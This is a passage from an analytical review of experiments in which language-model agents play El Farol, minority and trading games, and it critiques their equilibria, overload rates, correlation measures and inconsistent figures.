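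In an additional run with different starting positions, the agents gathered outside and entered together. After some discussion, several groups left together, which made room inside without leaving anyone outside alone. Takata and colleagues call this the best outcome for everyone, which assumes that the agents outside were content to be there. The run is still their clearest example of agents dividing themselves between the bar and the outside through conversation, which players in Arthur's game cannot do.

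A single run cannot show whether any of this would happen again. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the field in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They ran a society of 50 agents ten times from the same starting conditions, without giving the agents goals. Most society-wide measures were similar each time, and some of the same pairs of agents formed lasting ties more often than chance would predict. After the researchers adjusted for some agents being more sociable than others, the repeated pairings exceeded chance only in the original combination of model and personalities.

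Their agents had different personalities from the start, whereas those in the bar differed only in name and position. If Agent 18 was helpful because of where it started, it should be helpful again when the run is repeated from the same positions, and if it swaps places with another agent, that agent should be helpful instead. Takata and colleagues acknowledge that they used few runs, one model and one style of prompt, and leave open whether a larger model would bring attendance closer to the threshold.

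## Three or four agents sharing a limited resource

Takata and colleagues left open whether a larger model would keep attendance closer to the bar's capacity. Mori and Johnson compared large and small models in a conventional El Farol game and found that the large ones overloaded the bar more often. Their bar represents a shared supply of power, bandwidth or computing time. In each round, an agent either requests one unit or goes without. They ran the game 43 times, for 30 to 100 rounds each, with three or four agents and a capacity of one or two. The runs included 154 agents in total, counting each agent once per run.

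They conclude that "smarter AI-agents can behave dumber". Their agents overloaded the bar far more often than random players would have. But the payoffs encouraged them to go more often than the random players did, and the figure for the large models conflicts with another figure in the same paper.

### The prompt and the payoffs

The small models are GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, and the large ones are GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt contains the rules, the goal, recent attendance and three settings that an agent may use or ignore: an attendance threshold of 0.5, a weight of 0.5 for crowding and a weight of 0.7 for recent rounds. It does not mention that the other players are language models.

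Each agent also has one of six personalities. The neutral personality adds nothing to the prompt, and the other five each add a description of the agent. In these descriptions, a risk-averse agent prefers to stay home when in doubt, an optimist expects the bar not to be too crowded, and a pessimist assumes everyone else will come. A contrarian likes to do the opposite of what it thinks most people will do, and a trend-follower believes that patterns repeat.

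Mori and Johnson added randomness in two ways. In some runs, the software reversed the agent's final choice with probability 0.15. In others, it sampled replies at a temperature of 0.7, which varies the wording but may leave the choice unchanged.

An agent earns +1 if it goes and attendance is within capacity, or if it stays home and the bar is overloaded; otherwise it gets −1. Johnson, Hui and colleagues had used the same test of a correct decision for 101 simulated players in *Minority game with arbitrary cutoffs*. One player's choice seldom decides whether the bar is overloaded in a group that large, but it often does among three or four agents, and this changes which behavior the payoffs reward.

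### What a payoff-maximiser would do

The main comparison between large and small models uses four agents and a capacity of two. The table shows who wins at each attendance.

| Number who go | Those at the bar | Those at home | Winners | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Lose | 0 | No |
| 1 | Win | Lose | 1 | No |
| 2 | Win | Lose | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | Lose | Win | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | Lose | – | 0 | No |

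Attendance of three is an equilibrium even though the bar is overloaded. If one of the three losing guests stays home instead, the remaining two don't overload the bar, so the agent who switched still loses. The equilibrium is weak because switching leaves that agent's payoff unchanged. *The minority game* (Kets, 2007) describes the same indifference in that game's pure equilibria. Four agents could therefore settle into overloading the bar every round, with none able to improve its payoff by changing only its own choice.

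To find the symmetric mixed equilibrium, take one agent and suppose that each of the other three goes with probability p. If at most one of them goes, our agent wins by going. If all three go, it wins by staying home. If exactly two go, it loses either way, because its own visit would cause the overload. Going and staying are equally good when

P(at most 1 of the 3 others goes) = P(all 3 others go),

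or

(1−p)³ + 3p(1−p)² = p³.

The solution is p ≈ 0.653. The probability that at least three of the four agents go is 4p³(1−p) + p⁴, or about 57 percent. Average attendance is 2.6, and each agent wins in only 28 percent of rounds.

Under capacity-matching random play, each agent here goes with probability 1/2, which gives an overload rate of 31.25 percent. But if the other three play this way, an agent wins half the time by going and one time in eight by staying home, so it would maximise its payoff by going every round.

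The gap between the two ways of playing depends on the size of the group and the bar.

| Agents | Capacity | Capacity-matching probability | Its overload rate | Symmetric equilibrium probability | Its overload rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 25.9% | 0.500 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 29.6% | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.500 | 31.25% | 0.653 | 57% |

With three agents and one place, the game is a three-player minority game, for which Kets gives the same equilibrium probability of one half. With three agents and two places, an agent who stays home can never win, because the bar is overloaded only when all three go. Going is therefore at least as good as staying whatever the others do, and in the only symmetric equilibrium all three go and overload the bar every round.

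### Large models, small models and the random baseline

For four agents sharing two places, Mori and Johnson report overload rates of 53.8 percent for the small models and 72.5 percent for the large ones, which are 1.72 and 2.32 times the random baseline of 31.25 percent.

The small models' overload rate of 54 percent is close to the symmetric equilibrium's 57 percent, though. This doesn't show that they were playing the equilibrium, since many combinations of habits would give the same rate. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that language-model agents in a network resource game and a market game tended to cooperate instead of converging to Nash equilibria. But the small models' overload rate isn't a sign of poor reasoning, because they were told to maximise payoffs that reward going this often.

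The large models' overload rate is still about 16 points above that of the symmetric equilibrium. This gap is harder to justify, although an equilibrium in which three agents attend regularly would produce even more overloads.

Mori and Johnson defend the random baseline as a safety standard because overloading a power grid or a network can be dangerous. The baseline matches average attendance to capacity through choices that are hard to predict. They acknowledge that a lower probability of attending would cause fewer overloads but leave more capacity unused.

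This standard is reasonable for an engineer choosing between a language model and a random-number generator to control a device. It is less suitable for judging how well the models reasoned, because their stated goal was payoff, not safety.

With four agents and two places, the coin-toss baseline is safer and also gives the group more winners. If all four agents go with the same probability p, the expected number of winners per round is 4p(1−p) × [1 + p(1−p)]. This is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 1.25, compared with 1.11 in the symmetric equilibrium. But when the others toss coins, each agent has a reason to go more than half the time. Better individual reasoning would not remove that incentive, but an engineer could remove it by changing the payoffs or telling the agents to act for the group.

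### From cautious agents to optimists

Mori and Johnson also tested groups in which all three agents had the same personality and the bar had one place. They tested four personalities, always with large models. Overload ranged from 25 percent for the risk-averse agents to 89 percent for the optimists.

The table's last two columns show what each overload rate would imply if the agents chose independently. The second-to-last column gives the probability of going that would produce that rate, and the last gives the average number of winners that would result. At most one of the three agents can win in any round.

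| Group | Overload rate | Diversity score | Implied probability of going | Implied winners per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25% | 2.95 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Fair coins | 50% | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Contrarian | 70% | 2.88 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Trend-follower | 81% | 2.95 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Optimist | 89% | 2.98 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

Only the risk-averse group matches the random baseline of 25.9 percent, and Mori and Johnson note that the small difference between the two is well within chance. They call the group's play near-optimal, which is true for avoiding overload but not clearly true for payoffs. If the agents' choices were independent, the contrarians would have had slightly more winners despite overloading the bar nearly three times as often, because when two contrarians crowd the bar, the third wins by staying home.

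The personalities also come close to telling the agents what to do. A risk-averse agent reads that it prefers to stay home, and an optimist reads a forecast that makes going the right choice. The trend-follower's prompt gives only one example of a pattern: "If attendance has been low recently, it will likely stay low." An agent that follows this example will go, whereas an example about high attendance might have kept it at home. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives language models personas in a simulated race between companies and treats these descriptions as experimental conditions, not as measured psychological traits. On that reading, the 25 percent shows that agents told to prefer staying home do so about two thirds of the time, not that cautious agents have found a way to share.

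Personality instructions do not always work this well. *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test based on the board game Ludo, found that their effects were generally weak and sometimes the opposite of what was asked. When told to play safely, Claude Haiku captured an opponent's piece instead of making a safe move 88 percent of the time, up from 66 percent under a neutral prompt. The strongest effects came from a "greedy" persona, which named a concrete goal, advancing towards home, instead of a general style. Personality may have mattered so much in the bar game because the risk-averse prompt is also concrete, naming one of the two available actions.

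### Going too often or moving together

Agents can overload a bar because each of them goes too often, or because they tend to go on the same nights. Mori and Johnson emphasise the second explanation. They argue that models with similar training see the same patterns in the same short history, so their choices become correlated. If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the variance of attendance is

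Np(1−p) × [1 + (N−1)ρ].

A positive correlation therefore makes attendance swing more widely around its average. If the average equals capacity, wider swings usually mean more overloads.

Their own diversity scores give little support to this explanation. The score is N² divided by the sum of the squared correlations between all pairs of agents, including each agent's correlation of 1 with itself. It ranges from 1, when all agents move together, to N, when their choices are uncorrelated. All four personality groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98 out of 3. The contrarians' score, the lowest of the four, corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.14, and the optimists' to about 0.06. Because the formula squares the correlations, a negative correlation lowers the score as much as a positive one of the same size.

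The fair-coin control scored 2.80, lower than any of the language-model groups, even though coin tosses are independent. This is probably due to chance, because even independent choices show some correlation in a short record. Three coin-tossers would score about 2.81 on average over 30 rounds and about 2.94 over 100. The language-model groups therefore look about as uncorrelated as independent players.

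Mori and Johnson warn that a high score does not mean useful diversity. Three optimists that go nearly every round behave almost identically, but their score depends only on whether their rare nights at home coincide. If an agent always goes, its attendance never varies, and its correlation with the others is set to zero in the formula, so three agents that all went every round would get the maximum score of 3.

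The software's reversals could also have made the optimists stay home on different nights. If all three had chosen to go every round, reversing 15 percent of their choices would have made them stay home independently of one another. But the reversals could not have hidden a pattern of agents switching together between going and staying home. If three agents always agreed, going in half the rounds and staying home in the rest, independent reversals would still leave a correlation of 0.49 and a diversity score of about 2.0. None of the groups scored close to that.

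In three of the four groups, then, the problem was that the agents all tended to go too often. If the three optimists had always made the same choice, still going 79 percent of the time, the bar would have been overloaded less often, in 79 percent of rounds instead of 89 percent.

The diversity scores cover only groups of three, but the overload rates give some information about groups of four. When four agents share two places, an overloaded round has at least three guests. The large models overloaded 72.5 percent of rounds, so their average attendance was at least 3 × 0.725 = 2.175, above the capacity of two. Correlated choices alone could not have caused this, because they change how much attendance varies, not its average. If average attendance were exactly two, at most 66.7 percent of rounds could be overloaded, and only 50 percent would be if all four agents always made the same choice.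 The large models must therefore have gone too often, whether or not their choices were also correlated. The small models' overload rate of 53.8 percent could result from going too often, correlated choices or both.

Mori and Johnson recommend leaving the final choice to a random draw with a suitable probability. This would help whether agents go too often or make correlated choices, because it sets how often they go and makes their choices independent. Giving agents more varied prompts or models might make their choices less correlated, but would not help if every agent still went four nights out of five.

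### Three clusters called tribes

Mori and Johnson sorted the 154 agents into three types with k-means clustering, which divides data into a chosen number of groups so that each member is close to its group's average. They used the four measures in the table and a fifth, how much an agent's behaviour varied over time. "Overload contribution" is the share of all rounds in which the agent went and the bar was overloaded. The last row shows what an agent would average if it and three others each decided whether to go by tossing a fair coin, and the bar had two places.

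| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which it goes | Visits that find room | Overload contribution | Longest run without a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 13.1% | 73.7% | 35.0 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 62.4% | 20.6% | 10.6 rounds |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 73.5 rounds |
| Capacity-matching player (N = 4, C = 2) | – | 50% | 50% | 25% | About 8 to 13 rounds |

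Despite their names, the "opportunistic" agents go far more often than the "aggressive" ones. The types partly match the personality prompts. Nearly three quarters of the optimists and trend-followers were opportunistic, 58 percent of the risk-averse agents were conservative, and neutral agents were most often aggressive.

Mori and Johnson call these types tribes, after the factions in the novel *Lord of the Flies*. Two agents belong to the same tribe if their statistics are similar, whether or not they did anything together. The clusters group agents from separate runs, and an agent could not tell who else was at the bar.

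The statistics also depend on the run. Capacity and the other agents' choices affect how often an agent finds room when it goes, and an agent in a 30-round run cannot go more than 30 rounds without a place. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that mixing run lengths may have distorted the conservative cluster. Mixing capacities could distort all three clusters. Mori and Johnson report three agents that went every round, found the bar overloaded every time and never got a place. Those figures would fit a single run with three agents and two places, in which none of the agents would have earned a better payoff by staying home.

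They describe the lack of a "steady" type, whose play would resemble capacity matching, as their central finding. They say the conservative agents come closest, apparently with the case of three agents and one place in mind, where capacity matching means going a third of the time. But with four agents and two places, a capacity-matching player would look much like the average aggressive agent. It would go and find room slightly less often, and its longest run without a place would be similar. Individual agents in the aggressive cluster varied widely, so many of them may have played quite differently from a capacity-matching player, but the cluster averages do not show that steady agents were missing.

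### Two figures that do not fit

The aggressive cluster also raises a problem for the main result. Mori and Johnson write that it contains 19 of the 20 agents in their four-agent experiments with large models, but 20 agents would make up five runs.

If the bar was overloaded in 72.5 percent of rounds, at least three of the four agents were there in each of those rounds, so the four agents' average overload contribution must be at least 0.75 × 72.5 = 54.4 percent. The aggressive cluster's average is 20.6 percent.

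The gap would remain even if the 19 large-model agents were unusual members of their cluster. With the five runs weighted equally, the contributions of all 20 large-model agents must total at least 20 × 0.544 = 10.9. The one agent outside the cluster can account for at most 1, which leaves at least 9.9 for the other 19. The contributions of all 42 agents in the cluster total only 42 × 0.206 = 8.7, which is too small even if the 23 others contributed nothing.

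The figures could be consistent if the 72.5 percent came largely from other runs, or if one very long run dominated it. Otherwise, at least one of them is wrong. This matters because if the 19 agents were typical of their cluster, the overload rate in their five runs was at most about 33 percent, close to the random baseline and well below the small models' 53.8 percent. The large models would then have done better than the small ones. The run-by-run records would show whether the figures are consistent.

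### What else differed between the runs

Even if the 72.5 percent is correct, model size may not explain it. Mori and Johnson concede that the number of agents, capacity, model size, personality and source of randomness all varied across the 43 runs, and that they did not fully match the large-model and small-model runs. They also give no confidence intervals or significance tests for the comparison. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) make the same criticism and add that the groups had only three or four members.

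These other differences could easily be large enough to matter. Changing the personality of the large models moved the overload rate by 64 percentage points, so a few more optimists or trend-followers in the large-model runs could produce much of the 18.7-point gap between large and small models. The source of randomness matters too. If four agents chose to go every round, the bar would always be overloaded, but reversing 15 percent of their choices would lower the rate to 89 percent. The large and small models also differ in age; Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, is more than a year older than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

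Other research gives only limited support to the claim about size. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored copies of a model against a Nash equilibrium instead of a random baseline. In its two-player games, size did not predict performance among models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, but the two large commercial models did best.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) cites the bar result as evidence for the claim in its title, without mentioning the confounds. Its new experiment used the same payoff rule with seven agents built on much smaller models, of 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model predicted the next number in a list of past attendances, and software turned the prediction into a probability of going, so the agents did not reason about the game.

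Identical players going at random with probability C/N caused the fewest overloads when places were scarce, but a mixture of models that adjusted their behaviour after wins and losses did better once there were places for more than about half the agents. Johnson varied sophistication through the mixture of models, their ability to learn and whether they formed groups, which is different from varying model size. The comparison between large and small models also had two places for four agents, which is right at the threshold where these forms of sophistication made the least difference.

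## Stronger and weaker models in one population

Mori and Johnson put large and small models in separate groups, so no large model competed with a small one. But a company choosing a model may have rivals that use a weaker model or the same one. In November 2026, Chong and colleagues published an experiment on how much a better model helps when competitors use it too. They mixed a stronger and a weaker model in groups of 11 agents playing the minority game. A single stronger agent did slightly better than the ten weaker ones. Two or three stronger agents had no advantage, and six did clearly worse than the five weaker agents.

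### How a better tool can stop paying

The worry that a shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off predates language-model agents. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The paper proves that each firm may do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both may hire worse people on average than if neither had used it. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second chooses from the same ranking, with the same mistakes. Its own ranking would give it a fresh judgement of the remaining candidates. However, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that a shared algorithm does not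 seem to be a grave risk there.

Physicists had found something similar in the minority game. *Enhanced winnings in a mixed-ability population playing a minority game*, by Johnson, Hui and colleagues, simulated 101 players, some of whom remembered three rounds and the others six. Those with the longer memory won more than half their rounds, but only when they made up about 55 percent of the group or less.

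Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, tested language models on Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. A valid answer was worth one point, split among everyone who gave it. When playing alone, Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid answer 92 percent of the time and Phi-3.5 68 percent. With more players, Phi-3.5 scored higher because it could produce many different valid answers, while Llama had one good answer and few others. Raghavan let players choose their model, and in larger groups most would choose Phi-3.5. The agents in the minority game could not switch models to avoid a crowd.

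### Eleven agents and two models

The stronger model is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the weaker one is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In each round, every agent chooses side A or B, and agents on the smaller side get +1 while the others get −1. The prompt contains these rules, the number of players, the winning sides of the last three rounds, the agent's recent choices and payoffs, and its total score. It omits the fact that the other players are language models. Before choosing, the agent writes up to three sentences of reasoning, which the others never see.

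Chong and colleagues tried groups with 0, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 11 stronger agents. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and they analysed the last 50. They describe Gemini 3.1 Pro as a "frontier" model, which was true when Google released it in February 2026. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, it ranked second of 162 models at release and has since fallen to 42nd of 248. The experiment compares a stronger model with a weaker one and doesn't require the stronger one to be the best available.

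### The threshold share

A stronger agent can gain an advantage only if the weaker agents are predictable. Suppose that after some history of results, such as A, A, B, each weaker agent picks side A with probability ½ + ε. Here ε measures how far the weaker agents lean toward A, and at ε = 0 the stronger agent has nothing to exploit. A stronger agent that detects the lean should pick B. It does so with probability q, which measures its reliability.

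Count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. A weaker agent's average choice is then

(½ + ε) − (½ − ε) = 2ε,

and a stronger agent's average choice is

(1 − q) − q = −(2q − 1).

If stronger agents make up a share f of the group, the expected net vote per agent is

2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.

While this is positive, A tends to be the crowded side, and the stronger agents tend to win by choosing B. As f rises, their own votes push more strongly towards B. The two pulls balance when the expression equals zero, which gives the threshold share

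f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 from the groups with no stronger agents and q at 0.737 from the groups with one. The threshold is then 0.078/(0.078 + 0.474), or about 0.14, which is about one and a half agents in a group of 11. With one stronger agent, the ten weaker ones give A an average lead of 0.78 votes, and the stronger one reduces it by 0.47. With two, the nine weaker agents favour A by 0.70 votes on average and the stronger ones favour B by 0.95, so B becomes the crowded side.

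The threshold is lower when the stronger model is more reliable. If that model picked B every time, the threshold would drop to 0.07, which is less than one agent in 11.

Both estimates are shaky, however. In an experiment of this size, a crowd with no lean would have produced an estimated ε of 0.022 on average, so 0.039 is only just distinguishable from zero. Chong and colleagues estimated q from how consistently the lone stronger agent chose the same side after the same history, whichever side that was. This shows that the agent was predictable, but the formula also requires it to have been predictable in the right direction.

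### Herding and sharing

Beyond the threshold, the outcome depends on how the stronger agents treat one another. Chong and colleagues worked out two extreme cases.

In the herding case, every stronger agent keeps opposing the weaker crowd as if it were the only one doing so. In a very large population, its advantage over a weaker agent would be 2q − 1 + 2ε, or 0.55 points a round, as long as the share of stronger agents stayed below the threshold. Above the threshold, it would lose by the same amount. With only 11 agents the change is much more gradual, because chance often decides which side is smaller. With one stronger agent and ten weaker ones, the expected net vote is only 0.3 towards A, while the actual net vote typically varies by about 3.3 in either direction.

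In the sharing case, as many stronger agents choose the smaller side as can do so without making it the larger one. The rest lose that round, but none of them could win by switching. In a very large population, the stronger agents' advantage would be 2ε/f, which shrinks as their share f grows but stays positive. Once there are enough stronger agents to fill the smaller side, a better model does not increase their advantage, so the reliability q no longer appears in the formula. The advantage depends only on how far the weaker crowd leans and how many stronger agents share the gains.

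The difference is easiest to see with six stronger agents in a group of 11. If three of them chose each side, three would win and three would lose every round, so the six would average zero. The five weaker agents would then decide the result among themselves and lose about 0.38 points each on average. Chong and colleagues calculate a slightly smaller advantage for the stronger agents, 0.36, because they assume that stronger agents who misread the lean take no part in the arrangement. If the six herded instead, they would score 0.30 points less than the weaker agents.

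As in the bar game, identical agents would have to find a way to take different roles without talking.

### What six stronger agents did to one another

The table gives average payoffs per round. The advantage is the stronger agents' payoff minus the weaker agents', calculated before rounding. Volatility is again 1 when agents choose by independent fair coin flips.

| Stronger agents | Their payoff | Weaker agents' payoff | Advantage | Correlation between stronger agents | Volatility |
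|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 | – | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 | – | 0.89 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – | – | 0.16 | 2.59 |

All the payoffs are negative because at most five of the 11 agents can win. Even the lone stronger agent loses on average. Its ten opponents split five and five in roughly a quarter of rounds, and then whichever side it joins becomes the larger one. With the estimated lean, an agent that opposed the crowd every time would still average about −0.05.

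The same reasoning gives the payoff for tossing a fair coin. A coin-tosser always loses when the ten others split evenly and otherwise wins half the time, so her average payoff is minus the probability of an even split. If the others toss coins too, that probability is 10!/(5!·5!)/2^10 = 252/1,024, and the payoff is about −0.25.

The all-weaker groups, with an average payoff of −0.26, therefore did about as well as 11 agents flipping coins. They also resembled coin flippers in their volatility, which was 1.00, and in the correlation between their choices, which was zero. The all-stronger groups did much worse, at −0.40. Only 3.3 of their 11 agents won in an average round, compared with about 4.1 in the all-weaker groups. Flash-Lite need not have reasoned better to do better, because its choices hardly depended on the public history, which is enough to match random play in this game. Copies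 of GPT-3.5 did fairly well on GAMA-Bench for much the same reason.

When there were six stronger agents, they clearly herded. They averaged −0.46, which means they were on the larger side in 73 percent of rounds on average. They would have averaged about −0.25 by tossing coins. The weaker agents benefited, and their average rose to −0.13.

The correlations also fit the herding case. If agents share a lean but are otherwise independent, the correlation between any two of them should be (2q − 1)², or 0.22, which is close to the figures for two, three and six stronger agents. In the all-stronger groups it fell to 0.16, so those agents moved together somewhat less than predicted. Even a correlation of 0.16, across the 55 pairs in a group of 11, is enough to raise the volatility from 1 to 2.6. Volatility follows directly from the correlations, so it is not separate evidence of herding.

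The measured threshold is 0.13, close to the predicted 0.14. This match is limited evidence for the prediction, because the prediction has a 95 percent range of 0.07 to 0.25 and the measured value depends on treating an advantage below 0.05 as zero. Without that allowance, the measured value would be 0.17.

These results come from one pair of models, one prompt and one to three runs for each kind of group. The reversal with six stronger agents is based on two runs, with advantages of −0.25 and −0.41. The advantage of the lone agent is far less certain, since its standard error of 0.13 is larger than the advantage. No group had four or five stronger agents, so the reversal could begin anywhere between three and six.

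### A shared rule that ignores the crowd

Chong and colleagues tested whether the reversal happened because Gemini 3.1 Pro outwitted the weaker crowd until too many copies were doing the same. They calculated what would happen if the stronger agents shared a rule unrelated to the crowd. The rule opposes the crowd's lean after half of the possible histories and matches it after the other half. The agents follow this rule as consistently as in the herding case.

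| Stronger agents | Measured advantage | Herding | Sharing | Shared rule that ignores the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.28 |

With six stronger agents, the rule that ignores the crowd predicts nearly the same loss as herding. Six is a majority of 11, so if the six all make the same choice, they lose whichever option they pick. The rule also predicts the same correlation between stronger agents as herding does. The two explanations differ most when there is only one stronger agent, but the data are noisiest there.

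A more direct test is how often the stronger agents chose against the crowd's lean, which they did in 54 percent of cases (95 percent interval, 51 to 58). On this measure, herding would give 60 percent and the unrelated rule 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore have had some ability to predict the crowd, but less than the derivation of the threshold assumes.

The six agents lost because they shared a predictable habit, and a weaker model with an equally strong habit would have lost in the same way. Chong and colleagues suggest testing a middle-ranking model in the stronger model's place, which would separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of its strength. Their conclusion that "being different matters more than being best" is well supported for six agents in this one game, but until someone runs that test, the link between being better and being alike remains an open question.

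### The private random number test

If the problem is that copies act alike, private randomness might fix it. Chong and colleagues repeated the experiment with one line added to every agent's prompt. In that line, they gave the agent a random number between 0 and 1 that no other player could see, and told it that it could use the number however it liked or ignore it.

The correlation between stronger agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but barely changed with three. The stronger agents did not regain their advantage, which was −0.04 with two, +0.03 with three and −0.24 with six, though the last figure comes from a single run. The lone agent's advantage fell from +0.11 to −0.04.

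One reason is that the agents made little use of the number. An agent could use it as a coin toss by choosing A whenever it was below one half. The stronger agents' choices matched this rule 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, which implies that they followed it in about a sixth of their decisions.

That is far too seldom. If a stronger agent replaces a share r of its choices with coin tosses, its average pull against the crowd shrinks from 2q − 1 to (1 − r)(2q − 1). To keep from crowding the winning side, the stronger agents need r to be greater than

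1 − 2ε(1 − f) / ((2q − 1)f).

With the estimated values, stronger agents should randomise 26 percent of their choices when there are two of them, 56 percent when there are three and 86 percent when there are six. A lone stronger agent should not randomise, since it is below the threshold and a coin toss would waste its information. The right rate depends on how many competitors run the same model, and the prompt did not include this number. A fixed rate moves the threshold and reduces the loss beyond it, but it also reduces the agent's advantage when stronger agents are rare.

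Even the ideal rate of random choice would bring the stronger agents little reward. In a very large population where six in every 11 agents are stronger, each stronger agent would earn at most about 0.06 points a round while ignoring its own judgement 86 percent of the time. Randomness can keep agents that share a model from crowding together, mainly because they would rarely act on the model's judgement.

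The number also changed the agents in ways that coin-tossing does not explain. The drop in the stronger agents' predictability was too large for a sixth of their choices to account for. The weaker agents mentioned the number in 88 percent of their explanations but followed the simple rule only 52 percent of the time. Even so, in groups of their own they improved from −0.26 to −0.21, and their volatility fell to 0.67, whereas independent coin tosses would have left it at 1. Chong and colleagues gave the number to both models at once, so the comparison between the two is hard to interpret. Giving it only to the stronger agents would be a cleaner test.

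### When acting alike helps

In the minority game, a correct signal becomes wrong once too many players act on it, but traders in a financial market can all be right when they act alike, because their buying moves an underpriced share towards its proper value.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) first gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that the price gap explained, then measured how closely each pair of models matched in the rest of their trading.

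The correlation was higher for more capable pairs. Ross and colleagues measured capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning and with scores from people's votes on chatbot answers, and both measures predicted the correlation. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs provide weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would.

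Such correlation limits the benefit of having many traders. If each one's unexplained behaviour has variance σ² and the average correlation is ρ, the variance of the group's average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first part of the variance shrinks as the number of traders, N, grows, but the second does not. With the seven models, the variance for a single model was 0.021 and the second part was 0.010. Adding more models of this kind could therefore reduce the variance by only about half.

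Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two thirds. Some of the traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model, which received a noisy estimate of the true value. With each of the three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as copies of the model replaced random traders.

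In a second version, every language-model trader also received eight comments each round claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling traders to use the lower figure. The price then became less accurate as language models replaced random traders. In a market of only language models, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders. With harmless comments, every trade the models made had moved the price in the right direction. With the misleading comments, the proportion fell to 68 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

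The simulation is good evidence that the same shared behaviour can steady or upset a market, depending on the information. It is much weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title. Each market contained copies of only one model, so Ross and colleagues never tested whether the higher correlation between capable models makes a market worse. False information that reaches everyone would also mislead traders who had no other habits in common. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, left the largest pricing errors even when the information was sound, but that was because it traded the most cautiously. The other two placed larger orders for the same price gap and corrected the price faster.

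Agents can also act alike without following one another. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic experiments on whether investors abandon their own information to follow the market, using language models in place of people. The models herded less than people and relied mostly on their private information, although instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd. This doesn't contradict the minority-game result, because copies of a model with the same public information can make the same choice independently. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to agents trading in live markets.

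### Mixing different models

Using models from several companies may do little to keep a group from moving together, given the finding that the company makes no difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides larger but less direct evidence on the same point. It compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more than others, so variety should help a little.

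Mixing models may help more in a game without a correct answer. Raghavan varied the prompt and temperature in 33 ways for each of six small models playing Scattergories. A program that sorted these versions only by the answers they favoured grouped them perfectly by model. Changing the model affected the answers far more than rewording the prompt did, even though some prompts asked for answers nobody else would think of.

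Mixing different models can also cause instability, however. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated market in which six agents forecast a price and earned more for accurate forecasts. The price rose when the average forecast rose, so agents profited by predicting what the others would predict. When six different models traded together, a price bubble formed in about half of 50 runs, though only two of the six models produced bubbles in markets where every agent used the same model.

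Saxena and colleagues also placed one stronger agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B, a weaker model that reliably produced bubbles. Gemini-3-Flash first forecast the asset's true value, then began to model the other agents' behavior and follow the trend. It made the price swings worse and earned an average of 536 points a period, against 388 for the Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini also gave up forecasting the true value, but more slowly. It dampened the swings and earned 320 points, against 406 for the Qwen agents in its market.

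## Can copies of a model choose differently without talking?

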